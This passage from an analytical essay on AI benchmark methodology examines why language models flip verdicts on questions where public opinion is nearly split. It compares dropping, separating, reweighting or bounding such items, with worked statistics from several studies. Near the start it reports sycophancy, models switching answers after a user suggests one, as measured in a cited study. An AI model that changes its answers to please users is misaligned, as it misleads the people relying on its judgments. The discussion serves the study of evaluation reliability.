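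Guo and colleagues' results lead to a similar conclusion. Llama 3.3's overall switch rate on economics was 9.9%, which implies that its sampled answers varied on only about 4% of the questions. About two-thirds of its switches therefore came from questions it had answered the same way 100 times.

However, some of those switches may not be sycophancy. A model might choose the same wrong answer every time from the ten options, but that answer may be missing from the four-option version. If the user then suggests it, which would happen by chance in one case in nine, the model can switch by returning to its original answer.

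A model can give consistent verdicts within one format and still change them when the format changes. In the Reddit study, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of the dilemmas, compared with 86.6% for DeepSeek V3. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the task, GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts and DeepSeek changed 19%. These figures come from only 100 dilemmas, but the difference is 20 points, and the models' consistency across repeated runs would have predicted the opposite.

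The same thing could happen in ValueGround. A model might choose "no" every time in words and "yes" every time in pictures, for example because it misreads a picture the same way each time. Its own split would be zero in both formats, but the question would still count as a reversal in every comparison.

Background variation explains a much larger share of the verdict flips after trivial edits in some models than in others. If a model mostly chooses between two verdicts, a new run should differ from the majority of three earlier runs between one-third and two-thirds as often as those three disagree with one another. For DeepSeek, that is about 4% to 9% of dilemmas, and trivial edits flipped the verdict on 8.2%. For GPT-4.1, it is about 1% to 3%, and trivial edits flipped 7.3%. Background variation could therefore account for at least half of DeepSeek's flips, but no more than about a third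 of GPT-4.1's.

### Whether models waver where people disagree

A divided public could still cause flips indirectly, by making models less certain. For that to happen, models would have to be less certain on the same questions that divide people, and the evidence for this varies widely by task.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model uncertainty on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 28 categories, such as joy, annoyance or neutral. Four models without task-specific training each labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. The rank correlation between human and model entropy was 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.23 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.24 for Qwen3-8B.

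A measure of disagreement based on so few human labels is noisy, which weakens any correlation. But noise can't be the main reason for the low figures, because RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the same collection of comments, reached a correlation of 0.47 against the same human labels. The choice of comments probably strengthened the correlations, since Inoshita and colleagues deliberately included a higher proportion of comments with full agreement or full disagreement than the collection has.

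The models' entropy also depends on how many emotions they list, as well as on how much their answers vary. A model could choose several emotions at once, so one that answered "admiration and joy" all 40 times would have an entropy of 1 bit without ever changing its answer. GPT-5.4 mini's correlation was 0.22 even at temperature 0, where repeated answers should hardly vary. Much of the correlation may therefore come from models listing more emotions for comments whose labels people disagree on.

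Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found a much closer match on opinion polls. They took 2,998 questions from American surveys between 2017 and 2023 in the Roper Center archive, and compared the entropy of the public's answers with the entropy of answers from ten open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They read the probabilities that each model assigned to the answer letters, which repeated sampling would approach as the number of samples grew. The correlation was at least 0.5 in every model for this measure and several related ones. On a smaller set of 38 Pew Research Center questions, the correlation for the answer-letter measure still exceeded 0.3 in every model.

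Although the models' uncertainty was similar to the public's, they chose the public's most popular option on between 27% and 43% of the Roper questions. Random choice would have matched it on about 26.5%. Moore, Roberts and Watson did not test whether models departed from the public more often on questions where the models were less certain.

Part of the correlation between human and model entropy may reflect the number of options, which averaged 3.77 but varied between questions. Entropy can reach 1 bit with two options and 2 bits with four, so more options tend to raise it for both people and models. Suppose half the questions have two options and half have four, and that entropy averages 0.8 bits with two options and 1.4 bits with four, for both people and a model. If the standard deviation is 0.3 bits within each half and human and model entropy are unrelated there, the overall correlation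 is still 0.5. ValueGround always offers two options, so a correlation produced this way would disappear.

A model's overall level of uncertainty needs to be checked separately from which items it is uncertain about. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026) compared how much experts differed over the values expressed in interview texts with how much a model's answers varied across prompts. DeepSeek's overall variability was almost the same as the experts', but its answers varied on different values. Qwen came closest to the experts' pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.457.

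If divided opinion made models uncertain, different models should be uncertain about the same items, but in SycoLens they mostly weren't. The models largely agreed on which accounts were more wrong than others, with a typical correlation of 0.92 between two models' shares of "wrong" answers. But the correlation between the sets of accounts near each model's boundary was only 0.25. The true overlap is probably larger, because estimates from 21 answers are noisy and few accounts lay near any boundary. Even so, much of the uncertainty seems to depend on the model rather than the account.

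Other evidence suggests that some cases are ambiguous for both people and models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that reasoning models tended to re-check their conclusions on the same dilemmas as one another, and that their verdicts were less stable on those dilemmas. Verdicts agreed across three prompt layouts 38% of the time where models re-checked under all three, compared with 76% where they never re-checked. On political texts, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that clearer coding rules increased agreement both among people and between people and models, although this finding concerns differences between annotators, not variation in one model's repeated answers.

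### How weak an indirect link could be

Suppose human division correlates 0.2 with a model's uncertainty, as on the emotion labels, and the model's uncertainty correlates 0.5 with flipping, about the figure for DeepSeek V3 on Reddit dilemmas. If division affects flips only by making the model less certain, and both relationships are linear, then

correlation between division and flips = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

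Human division would account for just 1% of the variance in flips, even though each step in the chain was real. With the correlation of 0.5 from the opinion polls as the first step, the product would be 0.25, which would account for about 6% of the variance.

The multiplication works only if nothing else connects division with flips. Vague wording, for example, could divide people and also make a model misread the pictures every time, without affecting how much its answers vary within either format. Without that condition, correlations of 0.2 and 0.5 would allow a correlation between division and flips anywhere from −0.75 to 0.95. Both correlations must also apply to the same models, questions and measures, but these two come from different tasks.

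The product is close in magnitude to the 0.108 that Wang and colleagues found between midpoint margin and reversals, but this is not evidence that the chain operates in ValueGround. DeepSeek's 0.49 is a correlation with each dilemma's flip rate over several rewrites. The ValueGround figure uses single flips, for which the second step would be weaker.

None of these studies measured human division, the model's own split and its reversals on the same survey-based labels, so they don't test whether human division leads to reversals through the model's split. A direct test would ask each ValueGround question many times in words and in pictures, then add the model's split to the regression of reversals on midpoint margin. If human division affects reversals only through the model's split, the margin should stop predicting reversals once the regression includes that split.

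Too few repeats could make this test misleading. Suppose the observed correlations are again 0.2 and 0.5, but 36% of the variance in the estimated split is sampling noise. The true correlations are then 0.25 and 0.625, and their product is 0.16 instead of 0.1. After adjusting for the noisy estimate, the researcher would still find a correlation of about 0.07 between division and flips, and could mistake it for a direct effect of public opinion.

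## Removing, separating or replacing near-split labels

Evaluators have to decide how to handle near-split items even if nobody has settled why models miss the labels on those items. They can drop the items, report them separately or replace the majority label with something that reflects the split in opinion, and each choice assumes something about the cause. Replacing the label can change an accuracy score but not a flip rate, which doesn't depend on the label.

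### Dropping the items

Dropping near-split items makes sense if their labels are mostly noise, but in ValueGround it would change little. For the May 2026 revision, which shows models two sets of images, Wang and colleagues sorted the country–question pairs into five equal groups by midpoint margin. The reversal rate was 33.3% in the lowest group and 30.6%, 29.6%, 28.0% and 30.1% in the others. The average is 30.3% with all five groups. Without the lowest, it is

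(30.6 + 29.6 + 28.0 + 30.1) / 4 = 29.6%.

In the benchmark's first version, the same step lowers the average from 24.1% to 22.9%. The lowest group contains 22% of the revision's reversals, barely more than its 20% share of the pairs. Dropping the two lowest groups, which make up 40% of the data, would still leave a rate of 29.2%.

Removing the near-split labels might even make the models look worse. In the revision, replacing words with pictures turned 21.2% of answers from right to wrong and 9.2% from wrong to right, a net loss of 12 percentage points. If the labels in the lowest group were arbitrary, gains and losses there would roughly cancel, and the whole loss would come from the other four groups. Dropping the lowest group would then increase the loss to 12/0.8, or 15 points.

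By the rough calculation given earlier, sampling error reversed only 60 to 84 of the 573 labels in the lowest group, so removing the whole group would also discard about 500 sound labels.

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter filter to the same survey, mainly to obtain better training data. They trained models to predict a person's answers to 16 value questions from a profile of 11 characteristics, including country, age, income, occupation and religion. When people with the same profile answered a question differently, the researchers dropped that profile's answers to it, which removed about 9.2% of the samples.

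This filter tests agreement in only about 32.8% of the samples, those with a profile that more than one respondent shares. The rest pass automatically because there is no second respondent to disagree. Two people who share a profile will agree half the time by chance on a question that divides such people evenly. But if ten people share a profile and each has a 90% chance of giving the popular answer, they will all agree only about 35% of the time. The filter therefore keeps lone respondents with unusual views and tends to discard common profiles, including some with broad agreement.

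Filtering did improve training. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, predicted 44.3% of answers correctly before training, 46.5% after training on data that included the divided profiles, and 47.9% after training on the filtered data. But Zhu and colleagues drew their test set of new profiles from the same filtered data, so the gain may apply only to people who would pass the filter. Even after filtering, accuracy was much lower on topics where answers were more spread out, with a correlation of −0.857. That correlation uses topic averages, so it is not comparable with ValueGround's −0.108 for single answers.

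### Reporting disputed items separately

Evaluators can report near-split items separately without assuming anything about why models miss the labels on those items, but they need a fair human comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for models that rate software. One of its three benchmarks used 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. Six people had rated how well each message explained the reason for the change, and the median of their ratings served as the correct answer.

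The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Spread of the six ratings | Messages | Raters with one another | One rater with the median of the other five | GPT-4 with the median of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| One point | 115 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Two points or more | 200 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
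| All messages | 400 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Over all messages, GPT-4 scores 0.75 when compared with a median rating, while a rater scores 0.78 on the same basis. Raters score only 0.69 when compared with one another, because a median evens out individual differences and is easier to agree with than one other person. On the most disputed messages, comparing both GPT-4 and the raters with a median reduces GPT-4's lead from more than 0.2 to 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance.

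Sorting items by rater disagreement can also produce a spurious lead over the human baseline. In a benchmark of code summaries with three raters, GPT-4-turbo beat that baseline by 0.43 on the most disputed summaries. He et al. then put one of the human raters in the model's place and identified disputed summaries by the other two raters' disagreement. The human rater led by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python summaries, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same test.

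The lead appears because some summaries are classed as disputed due to chance differences between those particular raters. Selecting these summaries lowers the raters' measured agreement with one another, but doesn't affect an outsider's agreement with them in the same way. One remedy is to have one group of people sort the items and another provide the comparison. The problem is severe with only three raters per item, but should be small with 1,000 survey respondents.

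Newer models showed a similar pattern. On the most disputed commit messages, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.50 and 0.56, close to the single rater's 0.57. On messages that all six people rated identically, the models scored only −0.03 to 0.30. These low scores overstate the models' disagreement with people, because most of the ratings had the same value across messages, and α then penalises a few departures heavily. On a different criterion, how well the message described the change, the three models scored 0.74 to 0.81 on identically rated messages. Human disagreement can't explain why these scores are still well below 1, because all six people agreed on those messages.

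Reporting only the unanimous items would be costly. On that criterion, just 34 of the 400 messages qualify. He and colleagues propose weighting items instead, using the expected distance between a random answer and a person's answer, minus the average distance between two people's answers. Items with a negative result get no weight. For a yes/no question on which a share *p* says yes, in a benchmark where half of all answers are yes, this gives

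weight = 0.5 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2(*p* − 0.5)².

The weight grows with the square of the distance from an even split, so a 90–10 question counts 400 times as much as a 52–48 question. This weighting almost removes near-split items without a sharp cutoff.

### Scoring against the full distribution

Another possibility is to keep a near-split item without treating one side as the whole answer. Suppose 52% of the public says yes and 48% says no. The table compares four models that answer this question many times. Its last column uses the distance that Russo and colleagues measured on Reddit dilemmas.

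| Model's "yes" answers | Accuracy against the majority label | Distance from the public's 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.48 |
| 52% | 52% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.02 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.52 |

A model that always outputs yes and one that always outputs no differ by 100 points in accuracy but score almost the same on distance. The model that splits its answers in the same proportions as the public scores best on distance.

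The distance requires repeated answers, because a single answer is always either 0% or 100% "yes". An evaluator could instead ask the model what share of people would say yes and compare its estimate, *q*, with individual respondents. Coding yes as 1 and no as 0,

average squared error = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term depends only on how divided people are, so no estimate can reduce it. It is about 0.25 on the 52–48 item, compared with 0.05 on a 95–5 item. Subtracting it leaves the part that depends on the model.

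Scoring this way assumes that a good model should accurately estimate how many people hold each view. It is a poor test of whether the model can identify which side leads. On the 52–48 item, an estimate of 49% for the majority view puts the wrong side ahead but is only three points off, while an estimate of 90% puts the right side ahead but is 38 points off.

### Leaving ambiguous labels open

Some items may have no correct label. For political texts that careful readers can classify in more than one way, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes ambiguity-aware bounds. The method calculates a result twice, first with every ambiguous text assigned to one category and then with all of them assigned to the other.

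Suppose a researcher classifies 100 speeches as moral appeals or not. Thirty clearly are, 58 clearly are not, and 12 could be read either way. The share of moral appeals is then between 30% and 42%. Counting each ambiguous speech as half a moral appeal would give 36%, but that assumes the two readings deserve equal weight.

The same approach works for a model's accuracy. If a benchmark has 80 clear questions and 20 ambiguous ones, and model A gets 64 of the clear ones right, its accuracy is between 64% and 84%. Model B gets 60 of the clear ones right, so its accuracy is between 60% and 80%. Model A can still be ahead whatever the labels are, even though these ranges overlap. If the models gave different answers to only three of the ambiguous questions, the labels could change the difference between their scores by at most three points, so model A would lead by between one and seven points.

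Bounds can also show that a finding depends on the ambiguous cases. The political-text study applied them to estimates of which groups of countries present climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches. Reviewers found 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous, and classifying the ambiguous passages in different defensible ways could reverse the sign of an estimated relationship.

To avoid reading every text, the researchers use disagreement among several models to flag texts that are probably ambiguous, then correct the result using a random sample that people have reviewed. The flagging step is risky for evaluating models, because excusing every item on which models disagree would excuse some of the failures being measured. For survey questions, the published vote shares show how divided people are without relying on the models.

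A narrow lead also differs from an ambiguous text because the question of which side leads has a correct answer, even though the survey may have got it wrong. If a survey of 1,000 independent respondents puts "yes" ahead 52–48, the chance that it has the wrong side ahead is about one in ten, so an evaluator could give 0.9 points for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The political-text study accepts this kind of averaging when a correct label exists but is uncertain.

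### Whether a model should choose a side

All these methods leave open whether a model should pick a side when people are divided. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) assembled ten datasets of questions that have no consensus answer, from moral dilemmas and social norms to unsolved scientific questions. For most datasets with recorded human answers, they kept questions on which no more than 70% of people chose the same answer. For other datasets, they relied on the topic's reputation for being contested or wrote questions about matters of taste.

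They tested five models, which are now old, in several roles. A model might answer the question itself, compare written arguments for the two sides, or judge a debate. In every role it could stay neutral by calling the question debatable or declaring a tie. The table shows how often GPT-4o stayed neutral.

| Type of question | Answering directly | Comparing two arguments | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
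| Matters of taste | 97% | 22% | 63% |
| Public controversies | 94% | 18% | 28% |
| Moral dilemmas | 84% | 39% | 30% |
| Who or what caused an event | 22% | 2% | 13% |
| Which explanation fits a story | 26% | 2% | 20% |

GPT-4o was far less neutral when it compared arguments than when it answered directly. It may sometimes have picked the better-written argument, since the instructions asked it to judge qualities such as relevance and depth. The differences between question types are harder to explain that way. The last three rows all use the 70% cutoff, yet GPT-4o called most of the moral dilemmas debatable and picked a side on most questions of the other two types. Its neutrality seems to have depended on the type of question as well as on how divided people were. In an early test without an explicit neutral option, it often picked a side.

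Radharapu and colleagues also compared the models' judgments with human answers on the moral, causal and story questions. The more consistently a model chose one side, the less its answers resembled the human distribution, which is nearly unavoidable on questions chosen because people disagree.

The 70% cutoff treats too many labels as arbitrary. A 70–30 split has a margin of 0.20, and nearly three-fifths of ValueGround's country–question pairs have a midpoint margin of 0.20 or less. But if opinion splits 70–30, a survey of 1,000 people would almost never show the wrong majority.

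Neutrality isn't always the right response. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may want a model to take a position on some disputed questions, such as those about alcohol, which is legal in some countries but not in others. ValueGround prompts models to say which option better matches a country's typical values, and "debatable" doesn't answer that question. Evaluators can also reasonably test whether a model can identify the winning side of a referendum that ended 52–48.

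Another reason to keep such items applies to benchmarks that compare countries. When two countries lean in opposite directions on a question, at least one of them probably leans only narrowly. Removing near-split pairs could therefore remove many of the cases that test whether a model can tell countries apart. A larger survey sample reduces the risk that the label names the wrong side as the majority. With 4,000 independent respondents instead of 1,000, the chance of a reversed label at 52% support would fall to about 0.6%.
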